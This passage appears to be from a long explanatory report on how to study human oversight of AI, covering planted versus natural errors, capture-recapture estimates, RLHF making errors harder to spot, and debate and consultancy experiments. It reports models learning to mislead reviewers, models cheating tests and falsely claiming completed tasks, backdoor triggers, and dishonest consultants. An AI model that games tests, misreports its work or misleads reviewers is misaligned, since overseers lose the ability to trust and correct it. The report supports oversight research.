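Even if the gap is real, the warning could have made people more suspicious rather than better at recognising a chatbot. If half the partners were chatbots, someone who never considered that possibility would call every partner human and be right 50% of the time, however obvious the signs. If the warned women caught 85% of the chatbots and wrongly flagged 15% of the humans, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 2.1. Unwarned women with the same sensitivity would score 52% if they suspected so few partners that they caught only 4% of the chatbots and flagged almost no humans.

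The warned score therefore measures whether people can tell when they try, while the unwarned score also depends on whether they think to try. A bank clerk checking for fake documents resembles a warned participant. Someone chatting with a stranger online usually doesn't, so the warned score will probably overestimate how often that person notices a chatbot.

A warning doesn't remove the tendency to assume that content is human. Cooke and colleagues explained AI-made media to their participants before the test, but the participants still accepted 61% of the items that contained it. In Clark and colleagues' GPT-3 tests, participants answered "human" two thirds of the time, although GPT-3 wrote half the texts. In all three countries that Frank and colleagues surveyed, participants also judged most items to be human-made when only half were. Telling people that half the items are AI-made would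 probably lead them to flag more, which would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

The instructions in an oversight study can warn reviewers about mistakes much more strongly than anything they see at work. Programmers asked to "find the mistakes in these code reviews" learn from the request that there are mistakes to find. Asking them to "decide whether to merge this change" is closer to their usual task, and they will probably catch fewer mistakes and raise fewer false alarms.

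The company with the AI code reviewer could go further by copying the method of Evans and colleagues. With its programmers' general consent, it could slip reviews with known mistakes into their ordinary queue and stop any bad change before it reached customers. The programmers would then work at their normal speed and with their usual tools, without knowing which reviews were tests. If one review in 100 contained a known mistake, the company would need 5,000 reviews to test 50 mistakes, so it would have to choose between running a long study and showing programmers a higher error rate than they normally see.

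## Obtaining errors for people to catch

An oversight study needs outputs with errors that the researchers know about. Researchers can insert errors into correct outputs (*planted errors*) or collect mistakes that the AI made on its own during a task (*natural errors*).

Researchers can plant errors in AI outputs or collect errors that the AI made on its own. They know exactly where a planted error is, but the AI might never have made it. They can usually use a natural error only if somebody has already noticed it, so the collection leaves out mistakes that everyone overlooked, which are the ones a study of oversight needs most.

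Suppose an AI's code reviews contain 100 visible mistakes, which programmers catch 90% of the time, and 100 hidden ones, which they catch 10% of the time. The average catch rate is 50%. The company asks one programmer to go through the reviews and turns whatever that person finds, about 90 visible mistakes and 10 hidden ones, into a test for others. A second programmer with the same ability will catch about 81 of the visible mistakes and 1 of the hidden ones, or 82%. In general, if h is the chance that a person catches a given mistake,

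catch rate on mistakes that one person found = average of h² ÷ average of h

where both averages run over all the mistakes. The result is higher than the true average unless people catch every mistake equally often.

### Estimating how many errors everyone missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch more. The share of marked fish in the second catch roughly equals the share of the lake's fish in the first. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Eick and others applied this method, *capture-recapture*, to software inspection by treating the defects each inspector finds as one catch.

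Suppose two reviewers separately check the same outputs. One finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%, and so presumably found about 60% of all the errors. If 24 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 40. As a formula,

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) ÷ errors found by both

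Together the reviewers found 36 different errors, so about four remain. (Chapman's version of the formula, which works better with small counts, gives 31 × 25 ÷ 19 − 1, or 39.8.) The first reviewer's catch rate is then 30 out of 40, or 75%. Dividing by the 36 known errors would have given 83%.

To use the method, researchers need the three counts listed in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017): the errors found by only the first reviewer, by only the second, and by both. The method also assumes independence, meaning that an error the first reviewer found is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption fails if the reviewers talk to each other or if some errors are easier to find than others.

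In the code reviews with 100 visible and 100 hidden mistakes, capture-recapture greatly underestimates how many mistakes remain. Two programmers each find about 100 mistakes, and 82 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 100 ÷ 82, or about 122. Together they found 118, which implies that four mistakes remain, but 82 do. The method accounts for mistakes that reviewers miss by chance, but not for a class of mistakes that hardly anyone sees.

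False alarms instead bias the estimate upward. If the first list is complete and correct but only 80% of the entries on the second list are real errors, the estimated total will be 25% too high. Somebody therefore has to verify each entry before the researchers count it.

Briand and others tested the method on documents with a known number of defects. In two experiments, 25 professionals inspected four requirements documents, which describe what a piece of software should do. The researchers had put 15 to 29 defects back into each document, all of which people had made while writing it or had discovered later in development. Reinserted errors are as realistic as natural ones, and researchers know where they are, just as they do with planted errors.

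A company could do the same with its AI code reviewer. If the AI overlooked a bug, a programmer approved the change, and the bug later crashed the service, the company has a natural error that a programmer has already missed. It can show the original code and the AI's review to other programmers. The sample would still be missing only the bugs that never caused noticeable trouble.

### Inserted and detected bugs in ChatGPT's code

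*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared planted errors with natural ones in code written by ChatGPT. The researchers worked at OpenAI and were training "critics", AI models that comment on faulty code. They tested both the critics and human reviewers, who came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data, on both kinds of error.

For the inserted bugs, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle faults to code written by ChatGPT. Each contractor could consult a critic and had to check that it missed the new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and themselves to find. The detected bugs came from answers that an earlier rater had scored low, pointing out a clear problem.

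Human reviewers' comments covered every clear and severe problem more often for the detected bugs than for the inserted bugs, which were more severe. These reviewers would therefore have looked worse in a study that used only the inserted bugs than in one that used only the detected bugs.

The comparison doesn't show that planted errors are generally harder to catch than natural ones. The contractors had deliberately made their bugs hard to find, and the natural bugs were all ones that a person had already caught. The comparison therefore left out the ChatGPT mistakes that no rater had noticed.

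McAleese and colleagues found signs of such mistakes in answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. They ran a critic on a large number of these answers and, wherever it reported a problem, asked another person to review the answer with the critic's comments. In 24% of those cases, the person agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without a critic's comments gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of them.

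So the first rater had missed some faults, and a collection of detected errors would have left them out. But the two percentages don't measure how much the critic helped, because the 24% applies only to answers the critic had singled out, and some people may have agreed with the critic when it was wrong.

Planted errors can also distort training. McAleese and colleagues report that the critics, trained mostly on code with inserted bugs, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Human reviewers who practise on planted errors might develop the same habit.

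### Artificial faults in software testing

Software researchers have studied this problem for decades. To measure how good a set of automatic tests is, they often make *mutants*, which are copies of a program with one small fault each. A tool creates them by making changes such as deleting a line or replacing "less than" with "greater than". Good tests should detect most of the mutants.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked this practice with 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, developers had written or strengthened a test that exposed it. The improved tests also detected mutants that the old tests had missed for 73% of the faults. Of the other 95 faults, 32 needed better or additional rules for making mutants, and the researchers saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63.

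They selected their real faults from 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, keeping the 357 for which a test could reproduce the fault and they could separate the fix from other changes. Some of the discarded changes had fixed nothing in the code. The 73% therefore applies to faults that someone had found, repaired and reproduced.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that Just and colleagues had ignored the number of tests. Larger test sets detect more mutants and more real faults simply because they are larger, so the two detection rates rise together. When Papadakis and colleagues compared test sets of equal size on 420 real faults in C and Java programs, the correlation was weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. Even so, the test sets that detected the most mutants found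 significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size.

Artificial faults are useful for improving tests but are poor predictors of how many real faults those tests will detect. Planted errors may have a similar limitation in studies of human reviewers. Reviewers who take an hour will probably catch more errors, both planted and natural, than reviewers who take five minutes. A study using planted errors could therefore rank the two groups correctly and still misestimate the share of natural errors each group catches.

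How errors are planted also matters. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants made by a tool resembled real faults, while faults that people had inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. This agrees with the result for ChatGPT's code. Someone who inserts a fault for a test naturally tries to hide it, rather than deleting a line at random as a tool might.

These results may not carry over to new kinds of software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that later studies of conventional programs also found mutants closely linked to real bugs, but that nobody had yet checked systematically whether this holds for deep learning systems. All of this research also concerns automatic tests rather than human reviewers, who can get tired or skim.

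### Size and direction of a planted error

In Dong and colleagues' study of an AI judge for teaching videos, the experts' catch rate of 44% was an average over planted errors of different sizes. They caught more of the larger ones:

| Distance from the judge's original score | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The experts' result therefore depended on how far the researchers had moved the scores. If the researchers had used only two-point errors, the result would have been 29%.

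The judge's own errors were mostly smaller than that. Of the 86 scores that Dong and colleagues had not altered, 80 were within one point of their reference score. The researchers treated these 80 as sound and excluded the other six from this analysis. Those six were fairly large natural errors, and all twelve experts had judged them, so the 72 judgements could have provided a rough catch rate for natural errors to compare with the 44%.

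The judge was too generous on average, but 17 of the 26 planted scores were too harsh. Experts caught 51% of the overly generous scores and 40% of the overly harsh ones. The direction of the planted errors therefore probably leads the study to underestimate how well experts would catch this judge's real mistakes, though the size of the errors probably has the opposite effect.

In one video, the narrator made a natural error by placing the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, although it happens before meiosis begins. All twelve experts accepted this explanation as essentially correct when they first rated the video, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge pointed out the mistake. Dong and colleagues' screening had excluded planted errors of this sort.

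Experts also didn't always act on the errors they caught. They could change their own rating after seeing the judge's score, and did so in 21% of cases when the score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound.

### Planted errors that match the checks

A test of an automatic checker shows how far results for planted and natural errors can differ. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) studied a system that answers questions about a database. An AI model turns the question into a query and writes an answer from the result. A checker then calculates a confidence score and decides whether to show the answer, show it with a warning or withhold it.

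Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. When an error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model write a new answer from the result, so that no mismatch between text and numbers could give the error away. They also measured how the checker treated wrong answers that the model had produced on its own.

| | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Difference |
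|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, average of eight kinds | 37.3% | 88.8% | 51.5 points |
| The model's own errors | 35.7% | 43.7% | 8.0 points |

The right answers in the first row are the original versions of the answers that the researchers altered. The checker withheld 70% to 100% of the planted errors, depending on the kind of error, and these results alone would have made it look highly effective. But it also withheld more than a third of the right answers, so its 43.7% rate for natural errors was little better than withholding answers indiscriminately.

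The planted errors came from the list of failures that the checker's designers had built it to catch. For example, some queries named a nonexistent table, and one of the checks looked for that. The checker withheld all 60 of these answers, but the model rarely invented tables. Its natural mistakes were more often valid queries that answered a different question from the one asked.

Venkat and Anjali illustrate this with a question about how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The obvious query counts the rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2. The right answer is 213, but the query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. Nothing in the query or the arithmetic is wrong, so a check for broken queries finds nothing.

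The set of natural errors also depends on who or what judges the answers. In this study, another AI model compared the answers with reference solutions and labelled 410 of 1,515 as wrong. When Venkat and Anjali rebuilt the labeller and ran it again, it was more lenient, changing 114 labels from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong.

The study tested software, not people, but researchers who plant errors for human reviewers can make the same mistake. They will tend to plant the kinds of error they know about, and experienced reviewers probably know about them too.

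### Errors of omission

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they all caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures.

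The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The final scores therefore reflect a deliberate increase in difficulty, and Litvak says nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers. The test also didn't measure false alarms.

Because the number of errors was known, the results can also be used to check capture-recapture's assumption that systems miss errors independently. If that assumption held for the best-scoring model from each of the three AI companies and the two commercial tools, multiplying their miss rates gives about a 2% chance that all five would miss a given error. That predicts about two such errors among the 100, but at least seven were missed by all five. The systems tended to miss the same errors, as one would expect if omissions are hard for every system.

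Omissions are also common among natural errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note that the clinician signs. In the earlier audits it compares, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. The lower figure comes from one of two commercial products that Biro and others tested, and the higher from notes that Kernberg and others obtained from ChatGPT-4.

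In Fox and colleagues' audit of 565 notes from three products, omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors. The scribes may have differed from those in other audits, but the standards for what counts as an error also differed. Fox and colleagues had AI models check a long list of suspected errors and told them to reject any they reasonably could. On a sample of 1,295 suspected errors, the same model with the same evidence confirmed 9.3% under this strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. One earlier study counted notes instead of errors and reported omissions in 18% of them, close to the 15.4% of notes in Fox and colleagues' audit.

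A study that tests clinicians only with false statements inserted into notes would therefore leave out somewhere between a quarter and most of the errors that scribes make. It would probably also overestimate the clinicians' catch rate, because a false statement on the page can arouse suspicion, whereas noticing an omission requires remembering what the patient said. Researchers can plant omissions by deleting sentences. Reweighting the results by type of error would also help, but it requires knowing how common each type is, and the published shares for scribes differ widely.

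### Letting the AI make the mistake

For part of their audit, Fox and colleagues instead wrote 30 consultations containing traps (details of a kind that AI scribes tend to mishandle) and had the scribes write the notes. Researchers then know where a mistake is likely and what the correct note would contain, but the AI makes the mistake itself. The drawback is that the AI often avoids the trap. Only 22 of the 120 notes from these consultations contained a confirmed error, compared with 99 of the 228 notes from recorded consultations between real doctors and actors playing patients.

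Researchers can use tasks with an answer key to find natural errors that no human has noticed. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT write many solutions to difficult programming problems and ran each problem's tests to see which solutions worked. They then showed contractors one working and one failing solution and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. With enough attempts per problem, the researchers found pairs that people struggled to tell apart.

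The tests identified these errors without a person having to spot them first, so errors that are hard for people to spot stayed in the set. But the method works only where an automatic test or a trusted answer exists. It can't supply errors in a legal strategy or a research plan, where reviewers are most likely to disagree about what counts as a mistake.

### How training on approval selects errors

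Companies train many AI models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Training tends to remove the mistakes raters notice, because they mark those outputs down, but it can leave the mistakes they miss.

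Take a model that makes 20 mistakes in a certain amount of work. Ten are visible, and reviewers catch them 90% of the time. The other ten are hidden, and reviewers catch them 10% of the time. Training then removes nine of the visible mistakes:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mistakes | 10 | 1 |
| Hidden mistakes | 10 | 10 |
| Caught | 10 | 1.9 |
| Missed | 10 | 9.1 |
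| Catch rate | 50% | 17% |

The number of mistakes has fallen by almost half, but the number that get past reviewers has fallen by only 9%. Training has mostly removed the mistakes that reviewers would catch, as a pilot does when researchers keep only the items that raters missed. Researchers should therefore take the errors for an oversight study from the finished product, not from an early version.

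#### An experiment on the same questions

The table assumes that training only removes mistakes, but it could also make the remaining ones more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they describe as the first systematic study of the problem. They trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People judged whether the models' outputs from before and after RLHF were right. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each one, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code.

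Wen and colleagues used three training signals. Of the two for the questions, one predicted judgements people had made on the same kind of task, and the other predicted general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of a problem's tests. They chose this rule because the students in a pilot had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

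| Training signal | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task judgements | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

These rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change can't come from a different mix of questions. The models hardly became more accurate overall. In the worked example, training removes mistakes and leaves mainly hidden ones, but here the mistakes stayed and became harder to see.

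Wen and colleagues describe how this happened. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. The models' arguments for wrong answers to questions contained fewer contradictions after training, and the evidence they made up was more persuasive. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they were not making less effort.

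Both models in the experiment had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. Three minutes was too short to read the texts properly, so people with more time might have caught more errors. In programming, Wen and colleagues had built the students' known weakness into the reward. The fall with general preferences is better evidence about ordinary training, because nobody had designed that reward around the judges' habits.

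Wen and colleagues found another gap between planted and natural errors. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write faulty code when it saw a certain trigger. Their detector, which used the model's internal activity, separated faulty programs from sound ones almost perfectly. A similar detector did little better than chance on programs whose faults RLHF had made convincing. A method that catches deliberate sabotage may therefore miss mistakes that ordinary training has made hard to see.

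#### The case for expecting worse, and a reply

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives more recent examples of misleading work. When a coding task was impossible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task in 29% of samples. These figures measure how often the models mislead, not how often a reviewer would notice. The paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

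Its argument concerns what will happen when AI agents do much of the research meant to keep later AI systems safe. The agents' work will probably contain errors unlike human mistakes, as well as errors that training has left in because judges tend to miss them. For instance, an agent might save a secret test of another model's honesty under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to that model. Reviewers wouldn't think to check for this, because no human colleague would do it.

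Adding reviewers may not help much, because people share many of their biases. If they all overlook the same kind of error, capture-recapture will estimate that hardly any errors are left. In most fields, later experiments or failures in use eventually expose a mistake. The paper argues that safety research can't rely on this, since the failure that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

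This selection depends, however, on what the training rewards. If developers train a model on quick human approval, it will keep the errors that people miss when they look quickly. If they use automatic tests, or give raters more time and better tools, training will remove many of those errors too. Wen and colleagues' own results support this. When they rewarded a model for being correct instead of for seeming correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

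This reply is convincing for code with thorough tests, but weaker for work without an answer key, where somebody still has to judge whether an argument holds. AI critics may catch some of what people miss, as they did in the "flawless" answers, but they struggled to help contractors choose between working and failing solutions to the difficult programming problems. Those solutions had taken many attempts to produce, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs in the ones that failed.

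The paper suggests testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and on finished research that is too recent for the model to have learned the outcome. Both would provide natural errors and an independent way to identify them. Researchers could then repeat the test after each round of training to see whether the number of errors reviewers miss is falling as fast as the total number of errors.

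## Choosing the questions in experiments on human supervision

Experiments on supervising capable AI usually involve a model, non-experts who know less than the model about the task, and experts who know more. The non-experts try to get correct answers out of the model, and researchers check those answers against the experts'. Ajeya Cotra named this design *sandwiching* in a 2021 proposal because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts stand in for people who may one day supervise AI systems that know more than any expert.

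Many of these experiments test *assisted supervision*, in which people judge an AI's output with help from another AI, such as a critique or a debate. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures such methods by the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision.

For this design, researchers keep only questions that non-experts get wrong and experts agree on. Non-experts don't need help with a question they can answer alone, and nobody can mark the answers to a question if experts disagree about it.

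Testing only questions that non-experts find hard can make AI assistance look more useful than it would be in everyday work. Suppose the assistance raises non-experts' accuracy from 35% to 60% on hard questions and changes nothing on questions they can already answer. If hard questions make up a tenth of those in everyday work, the average gain there is 2.5 percentage points, not the 25 measured in the experiment. Even that gain would disappear if the assistance misled people on 3% of the easy questions.

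### GPQA: questions that defeat a web search

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) created *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with this kind of experiment in mind. Experts who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote the questions. Two other experts in the same field tried each question, as did three non-experts with similar training in a different field. The non-experts could search the web for as long as they liked but could not use AI chatbots. Writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the non-experts didn't.

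The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly. The non-experts answered 34% correctly, although they spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would give 25%.

Many researchers use GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of 198 questions that most of the non-experts got wrong. Both experts answered most of these correctly, but the set also includes some that one expert missed, if that expert recognised the mistake after seeing the right answer. The experts scored about 81% on this set and the non-experts 22%, but both scores are biased because the same answers determined which questions were included. When OpenAI had other experts with PhDs answer these questions in 2024, they scored about 70%. Regression to the mean would produce such a drop, although the new experts may also have differed in skill.

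GPQA suits a study of whether supervision can work when people can't check the answers themselves. It can't show how often people catch a science assistant's mistakes in general, because users also ask many questions whose answers they can look up. It also leaves out questions on which experts disagree, although people supervising a very capable AI would face many of those.

### QuALITY: questions that defeat a hurried reader

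Debate researchers have mostly used reading comprehension, where they can create a gap in knowledge by controlling who reads the text. Their usual source is *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 6,737 four-option questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 words each.

Pang and colleagues tested each question on two groups. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Another three to five people read the whole text without a time limit. The researchers dropped questions that most untimed readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. They put the 3,360 questions that most timed readers got wrong into a subset called QuALITY-HARD.

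New readers then answered a sample of questions without a time limit. Their majority answer was correct on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others. So the hard questions are difficult mainly under time pressure, and a person who can spend an hour on them hardly needs an AI's help.

### When people already know some of the answers

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment on Cotra's plan. Participants answered questions from QuALITY and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question.

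| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Bowman and colleagues drew 100 questions at random for each condition, so the results apply to both collections, MMLU and QuALITY, as a whole. However, they did select the participants. Each task had five, and the researchers removed one from each for scoring too high without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They explain that the design requires non-experts who lack some of the model's knowledge or skill, and acknowledge that the removal creates a selection effect. If those two people had gained nothing from the model, including them would have cut the average gain from 18 points to about 15 on MMLU, and from 28 to about 23 on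 QuALITY.

The gain may not come from good supervision, either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly after more than one turn with the model. They suspect that participants often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

A simple calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If that person instead accepts the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right 57.2% of the time, they will score

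43% + 57% × 57.2% ≈ 76%

The participants scored 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points below the actual result. The calculation assumes the model is equally accurate on questions people know and questions they don't. If the model did worse on the questions people didn't know, this strategy would explain less of the gain. But the calculation shows that people can score higher than either they or the model would alone without detecting any of the model's mistakes.

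This advantage disappears when people know none of the answers, because they can then only accept what the model tells them. Recchia and colleagues tested something close to this by giving 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The participants scored 55% alone and 71% after chatting with the model, while the model alone scored 75%. Bowman and colleagues' result would therefore probably hold for other random samples from the same collections, but it didn't hold for subjects the participants hardly knew.

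### Debates with and without the text

In an AI debate, two models, or two copies of one model, argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. The first experiments with human judges used arguments that people had written.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, started from QuALITY questions and kept those with a tempting wrong answer. A wrong answer counted as tempting if at least three of the five timed readers chose it, or if more than half of the untimed readers named it the best decoy. The judges, 194 online workers, chose between this answer and the right one with 90 seconds of access to the story. Quotations picked to support each answer helped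 them, but adding arguments for both answers did not help further.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. They declined to choose in about 7% of responses, which are not counted as correct.

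A year later, an experiment with questions from the same collection favoured debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used only science fiction stories from QuALITY-HARD. They kept questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. They hid the story from the judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages the debaters chose to quote. The debaters were people too, many of them from New York University's debate team.

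Judges were right in 84% of debates. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, a single person argued for one of the two answers, chosen at random, and judges were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate no longer had an advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy.

The conflicting results have a lot to do with what the judges could see. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who can also look at the text, while Michael and colleagues tested whether a second arguer helps judges who can't. In the follow-up by Parrish and colleagues, judges without arguments were right about 81% of the time when they chose an answer. That is close to the 84% for debate, although the questions and judges differed. Five minutes with the story and some good quotations may therefore help judges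 almost as much as a debate.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid QuALITY stories from the judges but used language models as debaters. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% for human judges who saw only the question and answers. Judges' accuracy rose when the debaters were made more persuasive but fell when single consultants were.

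Hiding the text creates most of the difficulty in these experiments. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they had almost no basis for choosing. Debate would probably still beat guessing on randomly drawn QuALITY questions if the text stayed hidden, but its lead over consultancy might shrink because one quotation would settle more of the questions. The experiments by Parrish and colleagues give no reason to expect any gain from debate if judges could read the text.

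Experiments can give supervisors access to the source material or withhold it, depending on the situation being studied. A programmer reviewing an AI's code can open the files, but nobody can read all 10,000 medical papers behind an AI's summary. Researchers shouldn't use results from the second situation to predict how well people supervise in the first.

### Newer debates about facts

Recent studies have moved from questions about hidden stories to claims about the world, which judges may already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

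For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote their own questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question offered a true and a false statement. They designed the questions and the experiment so that about half the judges would start with the wrong general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements in three short turns.

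Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% afterwards, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 of 92 judges answering correctly. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is consistent with 41 and then 39 of 80 judges.

The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more wrong answers to correct. After the sessions it was about nine points ahead, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +24. The experiment is good evidence that judges improved during the debates, but weaker evidence that debate left them better informed than consultancy would have.

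A debate can correct judges who start out wrong but can also mislead those who start out right, so its benefit depends on how many of each there are. If c is the share of wrong judges it corrects, m the share of right judges it misleads, and p the share who start out right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × m

Suppose the debates corrected 22 of the 54 judges who started out wrong and misled 7 of the 38 who started out right. These counts are invented, but they match the published totals and give c ≈ 41% and m ≈ 18%. If 80% of judges had started out right, debates with the same c and m would have lowered accuracy to about 73%. At these rates, debate raises accuracy only if fewer than about 69% of judges start out right.

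People who start out right because they know the subject are probably harder to mislead than people who guessed, so the real loss would be smaller and might not occur. But Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges show that a high starting score isn't enough to predict whether accuracy will fall. Two judges started at 85%, and debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 79%, though the drop could be chance.

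The 16-point gain would probably be smaller on everyday questions, because people are more often right about those to begin with. To test this, researchers could draw claims at random from those that people ask an AI to check, and report separately how many judges were corrected and how many were misled.

### How often the AI is wrong

Researchers also decide how often the AI gives a wrong answer. In most consultancy experiments, it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues gave each participant four questions, chosen so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three, and told participants that the model was correct most of the time.

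Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%. Given the overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that participants were right about 82% of the time when the model was right, so they rejected about 18% of its correct answers. To show how much the error share matters, the table applies these rates to other shares and compares the results with accepting everything the model says.

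| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Accepting every answer | Questioning the AI, then deciding | Answering without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 25% | 75% | 71% | 55% |
| 5% | 95% | 80% | 55% |

When the AI is wrong on 50% of the items, people who trust it do worse than people who ignore it, and a researcher could conclude that reliance is harmful. If the share is 5%, trusting the AI completely beats the next best strategy by 15 points, so the researcher could conclude instead that people are too suspicious. Participants are equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones in every row.

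In general, questioning the AI gives higher accuracy than accepting everything only if

error share × catch rate > (1 − error share) × false-alarm rate

With these participants, the error share would have to exceed about 32%. Real participants would probably trust the AI more if they learned that it was right 95% of the time, so the table overstates how much they would lose by questioning it.

Accuracy also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. If 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, people who question the AI would catch about two of the five wrong answers in every hundred and reject 17 right ones. That is not worthwhile for trivia questions but could be for checking drug doses, where a missed error may do far more harm than an unnecessary second check.

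The error share also affects the case for debate. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Since judges were right 74% of the time overall, they must have been right in about 88% of the honest sessions. If the consultant had argued for the wrong answer only 5% of the time, judges would have been right about 87% of the time at the same rates, compared with 84% for debate. Debate is more accurate only if the consultant argues for the wrong answer more than about 14% of the time.

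Michael and colleagues chose the 50% share as a worst case for a model that may be dishonest. It also provides plenty of data on both honest and dishonest advice. But Recchia and colleagues point out that this split can't show what happens when people know that a system is usually right. As of July 2025, they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with such a method than with a modern AI that just argued for the answer it believed.

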